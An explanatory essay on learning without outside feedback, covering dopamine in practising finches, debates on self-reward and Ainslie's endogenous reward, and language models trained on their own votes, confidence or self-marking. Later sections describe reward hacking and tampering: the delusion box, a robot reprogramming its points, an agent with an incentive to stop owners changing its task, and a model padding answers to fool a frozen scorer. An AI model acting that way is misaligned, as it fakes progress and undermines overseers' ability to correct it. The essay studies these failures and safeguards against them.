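In young finches, dopamine rose when a syllable was closer to the adult version and fell when it was further away. The song then moved towards the versions that had come with more dopamine, according to the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025). The bird's expectations reflected a series of past attempts, not just the latest one, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) similarly reports that skilful singing raised dopamine in young finches that a Duke University team kept in separate soundproof rooms, where they could practise whenever they liked.

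In an author correction to *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin's team later disclosed that a file conversion had clipped loud sounds in 15.9% of their audio data. They redid the analyses with the original recordings and said their conclusions still held.

Because progress is measured against the bird's own adult song, the result is better evidence that dopamine steers the song than that it reflects a comparison with the father's song. Even if dopamine strengthened syllables at random, the song would drift towards the strengthened ones, which would then resemble the adult version. But random strengthening wouldn't explain why finches end up imitating their tutors well, or why cells in the 2016 experiment reacted as soon as the researchers spoiled a syllable.

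Together, the experiments suggest the following mechanism:

1. The bird sings a syllable slightly differently each time.
2. Its brain compares what it hears with what it was trying to sing.
3. If the result is better than the bird's recent attempts, dopamine rises in Area X. If it is worse, dopamine falls.
4. A rise strengthens the connection between that moment in the song and the version the bird has just sung, so the bird becomes more likely to sing it that way again.

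Researchers understand some of these steps better than others. Gadagkar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no one yet knew how the brain constructs the signal in step 3. One candidate for step 2 is a region next to the song system that receives input from hearing areas and connects to the dopamine cells. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) found that damage to this region badly impaired song learning, and that its cells reacted to disruptive sounds only while the bird was singing. For step 4, *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mapped the wiring of Area X and found that it matched key predictions of a reinforcement learning model.

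### Reinforcement or correction?

A bird that hears itself singing flat could sing higher next time. This kind of learning needs no reward, because the error shows which way to adjust and by how much. In the first section's terms, the error is feedback from a teacher, while a reward is feedback from a critic. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, a study of Bengalese finches, similarly distinguishes correcting one's own errors from learning by reinforcement. It suggests that dopamine may also affect a bird's effort and its response to errors it hears, so a change in dopamine isn't by itself proof of reinforcement.

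Another part of the 2016 study helps to separate the two. On some days the researchers used the burst of sound to spoil the syllable whenever the bird sang it low, and on other days whenever the bird sang it high. The sound was a displaced piece of song that didn't indicate which way to adjust, so the bird could learn only from which attempts were spoiled and which were clean. The four birds in this test still shifted their pitch away from the spoiled versions within a day, as expected from reinforcement.

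Experiments that block or remove dopamine provide evidence that it helps cause the learning. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, review work in which birds with less dopamine in Area X copied their tutors' songs poorly. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, interrupted dopamine signals in adults just as each song sequence began. The song gradually deteriorated, which suggests that birds need dopamine to keep a song as well as to learn one.

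Xiao and Roberts also found that, as a young bird's song matured, bursts of dopamine shifted from later in the sequence towards its start. This resembles the corridor in the first section, where the value of the food spread back to earlier squares. But dopamine at the start of a song can't reflect the quality of notes the bird hasn't sung yet, so it may have more to do with starting the song.

### Where the finch gets its standard

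The bird judges its own practice against a song it learned from another bird, usually its father. The review *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes an experiment in which young finches copied a live adult but not a song from a loudspeaker. The live adult's singing triggered dopamine release in the young birds' song system, but the loudspeaker didn't. When the researchers used light to activate this dopamine pathway while a recording played, the birds learned the recorded song. Dopamine therefore seems to help determine which song becomes the bird's standard, as well as helping the bird match it later.

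Young males also seek out the song they will copy. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) gave juveniles two keys, one more likely to play their father's song and the other more likely to play a familiar neighbour's. Early in learning, the birds on average preferred their father's song, and their preferences predicted how well they would learn. Hearing the father's song was thus already rewarding before the birds began practising it.

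Part of the standard, the rhythm of the song, seems to be innate rather than learned from the father. Makoto Araki and colleagues had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned the syllables of their foster parents but separated them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

### When a goal makes an event rewarding

Gadagkar and colleagues compare the finch to a pianist. An A-sharp is good or bad only in relation to what the pianist meant to play. A finch has one song to learn, but a pianist can choose a new piece every day, and the same note may be right in one piece and wrong in the next.

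Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that people's rewards generally depend on their goals in this way. They cite evidence that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they were aiming for. When the items in a set are valuable, people are faster to pick the best one but slower to pick the worst. This reversal suggests that value alone doesn't drive these decisions.

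Such examples show that goals change how people judge an outcome, but not that the judgement changes what they do. The more relevant evidence in Molinaro and Collins's review is that people can immediately value a new, otherwise neutral outcome, and learn from it, as long as it fits their current goal.

Suppose you are drawing cards from two decks. Most of the cards in one deck show a teapot, most in the other show a boot, and neither picture has ever been followed by a reward. If your goal is to collect teapots, you will soon favour the first deck, and if tomorrow you are collecting boots, you will switch. Your goal gives the pictures value as soon as you adopt it. Secondary reward can't explain this, because it depends on the pictures having come before something rewarding.

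This is the most flexible kind of reward in the evidence so far, but it is usually not the most independent. As Molinaro and Collins point out, most experiments give participants their goals. If an experimenter tells someone that teapots count as successes and then shows a teapot, the picture works much like the word "correct". The participant's brain still has to turn the picture into a reward, but the experimenter has supplied both the standard for success and the judgment that it was met. Someone who chooses to collect teapots, and can see what she has drawn, doesn't need anyone else to set the standard or judge the result.

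But she still needs a reason to choose teapots. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their theory can become circular, because people choose goals for their value, but goals also determine what has value. They answer that some goals get their value from other sources. A person may pursue a goal because it has been rewarding before or because she can work out that it will help meet a bodily need. She may also adopt a goal from others, for example by deciding to become a doctor after seeing other people do so.

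### How much came from outside

| | What the learner judged | What it judged by | Where that came from | What researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined meetings | How pleasant a scene felt | Its own likes and dislikes | Earlier life | Written scenes and their odds |
| Imagined holidays | A holiday it made up | Its own likes and dislikes | Earlier life | Names of places; a drug |
| Young finches practising | Its own singing | A memorised song | The father, with innate timing | Nothing, apart from measuring |
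| Goals and neutral events | Whether an outcome fitted the goal | The goal | Usually the experimenter | The outcomes, and usually the goal |

The finches are the strongest case of reinforcement without external feedback. The young birds' singing improved over weeks of practice, and nobody evaluated it while they were learning. They did need to hear themselves, but this gave them an observation of their song rather than an evaluation of it. The holiday experiment is the best evidence that people can learn from events they have made up, although it measured only a change in what they said they would enjoy.

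None of these learners invented its standard from nothing. The imagined greeting relied on an existing liking for greetings, the finch got its standard from its father, and even a freely chosen goal appeals to a person because of something they already want. Reward from inside the brain can turn such a standard into new preferences and skills, but practice alone doesn't test whether the standard was a good one. Females eventually judge a male finch's song when they choose a mate. Until then, a zebra finch raised with Bengalese finches can practise their syllables for months without finding out that other zebra finches sing different ones.

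## What stops an agent from rewarding itself for nothing?

If a young zebra finch's brain treated every syllable it sang as a perfect match for its father's song, the bird could skip months of practice but would never learn to sing.

Any agent that controls its own reward can maximize its return by setting the reward to its highest value and leaving it there. Suppose the reward can't exceed 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The highest possible return is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the agent gets it by fixing the reward at 1. But it then receives 1 whether it walks into a wall or through the door, so the reward no longer indicates which move was better. Once the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step, the reward prediction error is zero and learning stops.

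In the standard theory, an agent can't reward itself for nothing because the critic is outside its control. People seem to have more freedom, since they can promise themselves a treat for hard work and then eat it without working.

### The cake in the fridge

The psychologist Albert Bandura held that people reinforce their own behaviour by setting a standard and rewarding themselves when they meet it. A student might promise herself a slice of cake when she finishes a chapter. In *The Myth of Self-Reinforcement* (1975), the behaviourist Charles Catania objected that her waiting also needs explaining, since she could eat the cake at any time. If the cake is worth 10 to her and the effort of studying subtracts 4, she ends up with 6 by studying first and 10 by eating the cake straight away. Something must stop her from eating it early, and that may also be what gets her to read the chapter,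 in which case the cake adds nothing.

Bandura replied in 1976, in *Self-Reinforcement: Theoretical and Methodological Considerations*. He agreed that the waiting needs an explanation and thought much of the explanation lies with other people, who disapprove of unearned self-reward and set an example by being strict with themselves. People also learn that keeping to a standard pays off later. He still thought self-reinforcement was real, because the outside support is only occasional and in between people judge and reward their own work. The two never settled the matter, and in *Higher-order behavior classes* (1995) Catania still argued that Bandura's criticisms of behaviourism rested on misunderstandings.

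It is easier to see where the waiting comes from in animals, because an experimenter has to teach them to wait. *The Functional Role of Self-Administered Consequences* (Riggs, 1976) describes a 1945 experiment in which rats got a shock if they took food within three seconds of its arrival. Most of the rats learned to wait when the shock came three seconds after the food appeared, but they didn't improve when it came 12 seconds after.

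In 1972 Michael Mahoney and Bandura trained pigeons to peck a disc before eating from an open food tray. Whenever a bird ate without pecking, they took the food away. After they stopped doing this, one bird went on pecking first on nearly all of the next 1,000 trials, though it could have eaten at once. A second did almost as well for 800 trials and then became erratic. The researchers gradually raised the number of pecks required of a third bird, which soon gave up when the number reached nine.

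Mahoney and Bandura concluded that the birds were reinforcing themselves. Riggs thought Mahoney and Bandura had too quickly dismissed another explanation, that the birds were still avoiding a punishment they had learned to expect. Caplan's later experiment, in *Determinants of "Pre-Moral" Development in Pigeons*, gives that explanation some support. His birds kept up the pecking better when he made punishment during the test more likely.

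Riggs then tried a more direct test with 16 pigeons. Animals usually persist longer without reward if they had to respond several times for each reward in training. Riggs trained half the birds to peck once before eating and half to peck five times. If food that a bird gives itself works like ordinary reinforcement, the five-peck birds should have kept pecking longer without reward. They didn't, and Riggs concluded that food birds give themselves doesn't reinforce anything.

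That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. With so few birds, he could easily have missed a real difference. He also found that birds with free food in front of them kept pecking longer than birds with no food, as one would expect if the food helped. But the food may just have made the test more like training, when the birds had to peck.

The best evidence about people supports Catania. In *Self reinforcement effects*, Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues (1985) had people use self-reward to help them study. It worked when others knew their goals and failed when nobody else did. Self-reward added nothing to the effect of setting a goal in public. Bandura (1991), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation*, counts it in his favour that people who reward their own attainments usually accomplish more than people who only set goals and monitor themselves. Having an audience may explain this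 difference, if the experimenters could see whether participants had earned their rewards.

The student can eat the cake whenever she likes, but she can't feel proud of finishing a chapter she knows she hasn't read. Bandura includes feelings like pride among the incentives people give themselves, and notes that people get little satisfaction from a success they attribute to outside help. Catania's question is easier to answer for pride than for cake, because the student doesn't have to withhold a feeling she can't produce at will.

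### Reward as a currency

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) thinks people can produce far more reward at will than this suggests. He calls it endogenous reward, meaning reward that comes from the mind's own activity and doesn't depend on food, sex or anything else people evolved to enjoy. On his account, people "coin" this reward much as a government issues money, and like money, it loses value if they issue too much.

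Appetite sets the limit. A joke is less funny the second time, and a daydream gets dull if one goes through it again straight away. Resting restores some of the appetite, but not all of it, because the person has also learned what comes next. Ainslie (2017) illustrates the cost of impatience with a simple model in which appetite builds up at a steady rate until the person starts to enjoy it, then runs down at a steady rate. He compares three ways of using it, in arbitrary units of reward:

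| How the person uses the appetite | Number of times | Reward each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every flicker of interest | 17 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| When it first beats the alternatives | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| After an enforced delay | 2 | 4.7 | 9.45 |

Waiting is worthwhile because it makes the pleasure both stronger and longer. With the delay, each enjoyment is 1.5 times as intense and lasts 1.5 times as long, so it is worth 2.25 times as much. Ainslie chose these figures for illustration. The model also has no limit on how far appetite can build, so a longer wait would always be better, which can't be right for a joke or a game of cards.

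If waiting pays, one might expect people simply to wait. Ainslie's explanation for why they don't is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern that experiments have found in both people and animals:

value now = value on arrival ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1 per minute and a person can choose between a reward of 4 and a reward of 10 that comes four minutes later. Six minutes before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 and the larger one is worth 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, so she plans to wait. When the smaller reward arrives, it is worth 4 and the larger one only 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so she takes the smaller one. With the discount factor γ used elsewhere in reinforcement learning, her preference would never switch. The early reward is always available in imagination, since she can think ahead to the ending of a story whenever she likes.

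People therefore tie their reward to events they can't produce at will, which Ainslie calls betting. A solitaire player could declare victory at any time, but she counts a win only if she follows the rules. If she cheats, later wins mean less to her, and remembering this is usually enough to stop her. The event also has to be rare and hard to foresee. A sports fan enjoys a live match more than last week's, even if she doesn't know the score of either. Announcers who find something "historic" in every play make such records less exciting.

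A person also cannot choose how much a bet matters. Ainslie imagines a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who can make the next turn of a card feel extremely important. Nobody could win the money, although people do come to care that much about games over months or years. Ainslie takes his extreme example from a novel by Robert Coover, in which a lonely accountant runs an imaginary baseball league with dice. When a rare throw requires him to kill off his favourite player, the urge to cheat overwhelms his life.

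Most of Ainslie's evidence consists of everyday examples like these. He also cites an experiment in which people chose between sums of 1 to 24 cents at delays of 2 to 64 seconds. The longer the delay, the less they valued the money, even though nobody was paid until the experiment ended. They seem to have valued the announcement of a win, like points in a video game. In a similar experiment, however, the brain activity of about half the participants showed no such discounting. Participants did not make up the reward themselves in either experiment, so the results suggest at most that a reward can become detached from what it buys.

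Cheating may also spoil solitaire for a simpler reason. A player who has decided to turn over the card she needs fully expects to win, so the win produces no prediction error. Ainslie's concept of appetite also explains why a break makes the game more fun again, which this simpler explanation does not.

The cards keep a solitaire player's reward scarce without making it accurate. They aren't external feedback, and winning gives her information only about solitaire. Ainslie thinks this is one reason people prefer to tie their feelings to practical projects, where the obstacles are real and progress is harder to fake.

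### A limit that doesn't prevent bias

Learning from prediction errors has its own brake on self-reward. Suppose someone keeps imagining the same pleasant meeting, which she rates at 0.8 each time. Her value for the other person starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards the rating on each repetition, as in the study of imagined meetings in the previous section:

| Repetition | Prediction error | New value |
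|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.768 |

The value approaches 0.8 and never passes it. By then the scene no longer surprises her, so imagining it again teaches her nothing, even though she still enjoys it.

This limits how far one daydream can raise her estimate, but the limit is too high. If a real meeting would be worth 0.4, she ends up overestimating it by 0.4. She can also raise the limit by imagining something nicer, such as a scene rated 1, which would start her estimate rising again. A software agent with no maximum reward could continue indefinitely by making each imagined reward larger than the last, so that it always does better than it expected.

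*Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested how imagining a sequence of decisions affects people's later decisions. People tended to follow the paths they had imagined even when other paths were better, and the effect varied with how optimistic they were about the reward on the imagined path. A learning model reproduced this behaviour by adding a bonus to imagined rewards. For example, if an imagined path is worth 5 and another path is worth 6, a bonus of 2 raises the imagined path's apparent value to 7, so it looks like the better choice.

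In such a model, the person learns from imagined steps as Sutton's Dyna agent does, but with inflated rewards. Telling people how their choices turned out greatly reduced the bias. In brain scans, activity in regions associated with valuing things predicted the effect, which suggests that imagining the path changed how valuable it seemed and didn't just make it easier to remember.

### The delusion box

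AI researchers call it wireheading when an agent gets its reward by interfering with the reward signal. The name refers to experiments in which animals could stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. Ainslie reports that rats and human patients work hard to repeat the stimulation once it has started, though the rats' faces show no sign of pleasure and the patients don't report any. If the stimulation stops for a while, they often don't start it again.

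Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the problem for ideal agents with unlimited computing power in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the agent and the world. An agent that uses it can replace whatever its senses would have reported with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau considered four agents with different aims and argued that three of them would use the box:

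- The first wants reward, which arrives through its senses, so it sets the box to report the maximum.
- The second wants to reach a goal. It recognises success by what it observes, so it has the box show it that observation.
- The third wants to predict its observations correctly. The box can make them all the same.
- The fourth wants to gain knowledge. It already knows what it told the box to show, so staying in the box teaches it nothing about the world, and it has a reason to leave.

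The argument about the second agent also applies to the self-set goals described earlier. If Nair's robot arm could have held a photograph of its goal in front of the camera, it would have earned full reward without touching the puck. It could not do this, so it learned to push the puck.

The fourth agent has the same protection as the solitaire player because it can't surprise itself with something it has arranged. This protection only works if the agent is rewarded for knowledge rather than prediction error. An agent rewarded for prediction error could keep earning reward by setting the box to produce random noise, as with a noisy television.

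### Judging the future by today's reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues looked for ways to remove an agent's motive to tamper with its reward. They distinguished between changing the inputs to the reward function, as the delusion box does, and rewriting the function itself, and they used causal diagrams to analyse both. An agent has a motive to interfere with something if its actions can affect that thing and, through it, the total the agent is trying to maximise.

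An ordinary agent plans to maximise the rewards it will actually receive:

Σ γᵗ Rₜ(sₜ)

Rₜ is the reward function that will be in force at step t, and sₜ is the state of the world at that step. Since the agent's actions can change Rₜ, rewriting it is one way to raise the total. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent should score every future state with the function it has now:

Σ γᵗ R_now(sₜ)

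Suppose a litter-collecting robot gets one point for each piece it picks up. It could spend the day collecting ten pieces, or it could reprogram itself to receive 1,000 points for standing still. If the robot maximizes the points it will actually receive, it will choose to tamper, since 1,000 is more than 10 (ignoring discounting). If it instead evaluates both options with its current reward function, tampering scores 0, because the robot would pick up no litter afterward, and collecting scores 10. A person might refuse a pill that would make her happy to neglect her children for a similar reason, because she judges the result by what she cares about today.

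The result depends on several assumptions. First, the agent has to choose its actions by predicting what they lead to and scoring the predictions with a function it can consult. The agent in the corridor instead repeated whatever had come before a positive prediction error. If such an agent rewrote its reward function by accident, it would learn from the enormous reward that followed to do so again. A Dreamer agent plans ahead during training, but its reward predictor learns from rewards it has received. If the agent tampered once, the predictor could learn to predict high reward for tampering.

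Second, the present reward function must score the state of the world, not the agent's sensor readings. If that function counts the litter the robot's camera sees, a plan to stick pictures of litter on the lens still scores well. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the function to what the agent believes about the world, given everything it has observed. A robot that remembers sticking a picture on its lens would then not count the litter in the picture. This depends on the accuracy of the robot's world model, so an agent that is mistaken about the world would still reward itself for nothing.

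The function also has to be the right one to begin with. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function will keep a bad function as readily as a good one, and may even defend it. If the robot's owners plan to switch it to watering plants tomorrow, it has an incentive to stop them, because today's function gives watering a score of zero. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as though it will keep following today's function whatever happens, so it has no incentive to change or protect the function. However, this variant plans badly around real changes. It might spend the afternoon sorting litter to collect in the morning, when it will be watering plants instead.

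### Fixed judges, surprise and spot checks

The most direct safeguard is a judge that the learner can't alter. As far as anyone knows, the finch has one, because it can't choose to hear a bad syllable as a good one. But a learner can still exploit the mistakes of a judge it can't alter, as the Doom agent did with the world model it trained inside. Correcting those mistakes would take new evidence, and whatever lets in new evidence may also let the learner influence the judge.

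If an agent earns reward only for surprise, or only for learning, it gains nothing by repeatedly congratulating itself. This works well for curiosity but badly for other purposes. A robot that washes dishes, for example, should keep doing so after the dishes have stopped being interesting. An agent rewarded for learning could also exploit a loophole by forgetting what it knows and learning it again, since machines can delete their memories more easily than people can.

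Of these safeguards, only outside checks can reveal that the standard itself is wrong, and they needn't be constant. In the imagination experiments, learning the real outcome weakened a bias that more imagining would have left in place. Language models that train on their own confidence can collapse partly because they lack such checks, as the next section describes.

How often to check depends on how much the agent can gain by faking its work. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 and faking it earns 10, minus a penalty if the agent is caught. If the checker looks at one attempt in 20, the penalty has to be more than 180 for honest work to have the higher expected reward, since 10 − 180 ÷ 20 = 1. If the checker looks at half of all attempts, a penalty of just over 18 is enough. The penalty also has to reach the agent by a route it doesn't control, as when an experimenter takes away a pigeon's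 food and the pigeon can't get it back. An agent that writes its own reward could record the penalty as zero.

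## Can a language model train itself on its own judgement?

A language model can learn mathematics by reinforcement. It reads a problem and writes an answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The answer key is external feedback, and somebody has to write it. Researchers have therefore tried to replace it with internal feedback, a reward computed from the model's own outputs, such as how confident the model was or how often it gave the same answer.

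Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Internal feedback therefore only has to rank the model's answers. But if it ranks a wrong answer above a right one, training favours the wrong one.

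### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had models vote. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions of the test itself, without seeing the answers. It writes 64 answers to each question, and the program finds the most common final answer and uses it as the key:

r = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

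They tried this on several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
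| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 51.0% |

The Qwen model did almost as well when trained on its own votes as when trained on the MATH-500 questions with the correct answers.

At first, the Qwen model's most common answer was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 17 agree on a wrong number, 5 are right and the other 78 are wrong in different ways. The vote correctly gives 0 to the 78, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But the only answers it rewards are wrong, and the five right ones get a negative advantage. The 78 correct rewards therefore can't explain how the model improves on such a question. The improvement must come from elsewhere,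 such as practice on questions where the vote was right.

Two questions show what voting does if each is considered alone. On the first, the model is right 60% of the time. On the second, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how the share p of the most common answer grows when training fully optimizes the reward in each round:

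new p = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

The number k is greater than 1, and it is larger when the training lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. With k = 2:

| Round | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Wrong favourite on question 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 67% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 80% | 49% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 89% | 49.5% |
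| In the end | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The model's average accuracy rises by five points, but its accuracy on the second question falls to zero. Its average reward rises from 0.55 to the maximum of 1, so the reward doesn't reflect this loss. If the test had two questions like the second for every one like the first, average accuracy would fall from 40% to 33%.

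### Confidence as a reward

Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most computer code. Confidence doesn't have this limitation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward the model for being far from undecided. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average over all the tokens in an answer of:

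KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. U is the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. KL measures how far p is from U, so it is zero when the two are equal and grows as the model puts more probability on a few tokens.

Other researchers reward low entropy, by making the reward minus the average entropy of the model's predictions:

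r = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) ÷ n

Here Hₜ is the entropy at token t, and n is the number of tokens. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Self-certainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.98 |

Entropy can't fall below zero, so a model that is already confident has little left to gain from lowering it, but self-certainty has no upper limit. Neither measure depends on whether the more likely token is correct.

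Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared their method, Intuitor, with voting and with an answer key:

| Test | Before | Self-certainty | Voting | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 29.9% | 34.1% |

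Training on self-certainty worked slightly less well than training with an answer key in mathematics, but much better in programming, which was not part of this training. One likely reason is that the self-certainty reward covers every token of the answer, whereas an answer key is used to check only the last line. Models trained on self-certainty also began to write out their reasoning before writing any code.

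A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the school problems. Before training, it responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. Much of its improvement came from learning to give a usable reply, and it is unlikely to have learned school arithmetic from its own confidence.

### The model as its own examiner

A model can also read its answers and mark them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example. The model writes several answers to a request and then acts as the judge of its own work. In the simplest form, the reward is the mark:

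r = the mark the model gives when asked to assess its own answer

The model then trains to prefer the answers it marked highly. This works for letters and summaries, which have no single right answer to vote on, but the model's mistakes about quality affect its marks. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, warn that rewards based only on a model's own judgement are often unstable and tend to drift. In their method, a stronger model answers each question once, and the smaller model ranks its own attempts with that answer as a guide, so the standard comes from the stronger model.

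A model can mark its own answers more reliably when checking an answer is easier than finding one. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, finding 3 × 7 + 5 takes some searching, but checking it is quick. A version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained to follow instructions raised its score from just over 60% to over 80% by training on its own judgements. The version without that training learned with one wording of the checking instructions but failed with another.

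A model can also predict its reward without determining it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. This estimate replaces the group average in the advantage formula. An outside program still checks whether each answer is right, so the estimate is a value function rather than an intrinsic reward.

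### Rising confidence, falling accuracy

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer to each problem. At first the model did as well as or better than the same model trained with an answer key. Later its accuracy fell while its answers increasingly agreed with one another. The researchers tried five internal rewards and varied four training settings, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Under the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

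The rewards failed in different ways. One was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 but a 100-token answer scores only 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low entropy led to repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Self-certainty and voting deteriorated most slowly.

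Training was less stable when the vote included more answers. It collapsed within 180 updates with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted through a full pass with eight or fewer. A larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues reported that self-certainty resists cheating if the scorer is the model being trained. When they used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, the model learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model.

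That protection doesn't last. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with the same reward for longer. Between the 30th and 80th updates, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In another example, a model listing the divisors of 284 worked out that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off the list, then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher at the end of training than when the model performed best.

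Collapse seems to depend on how many problems the model trains on. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, it improved on other tests. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, so it can memorize some wrong answers without damaging its general ability. This makes voting safer for adapting a model to one short test than for training it on a growing supply of problems.

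Larger models collapse too. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, although Zuo and colleagues had found larger gains in bigger models over short runs. Across seven models tested by He and colleagues, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with an answer key. Short runs that end in collapse can therefore help engineers choose a model, using less than a fifth of the computation needed to train every candidate properly.

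### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains from them mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

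Random rewards ought to cancel out, because each kind of answer is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one. One explanation is that clipping, a safety limit in the algorithm, keeps them from cancelling completely. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability much more than, say, 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.1 can't go far past 0.12 or 0.08. The upper limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which is impossible, so only the lower limit applies to it. On average, tokens that are already likely become likelier. Qwen's mathematical models often reason by writing code, which suits these problems, and clipping may have strengthened that tendency.

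Another explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third view, that the effect of clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that they depend on how strong the model is to begin with. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The paper's training data don't appear to overlap with Qwen's.

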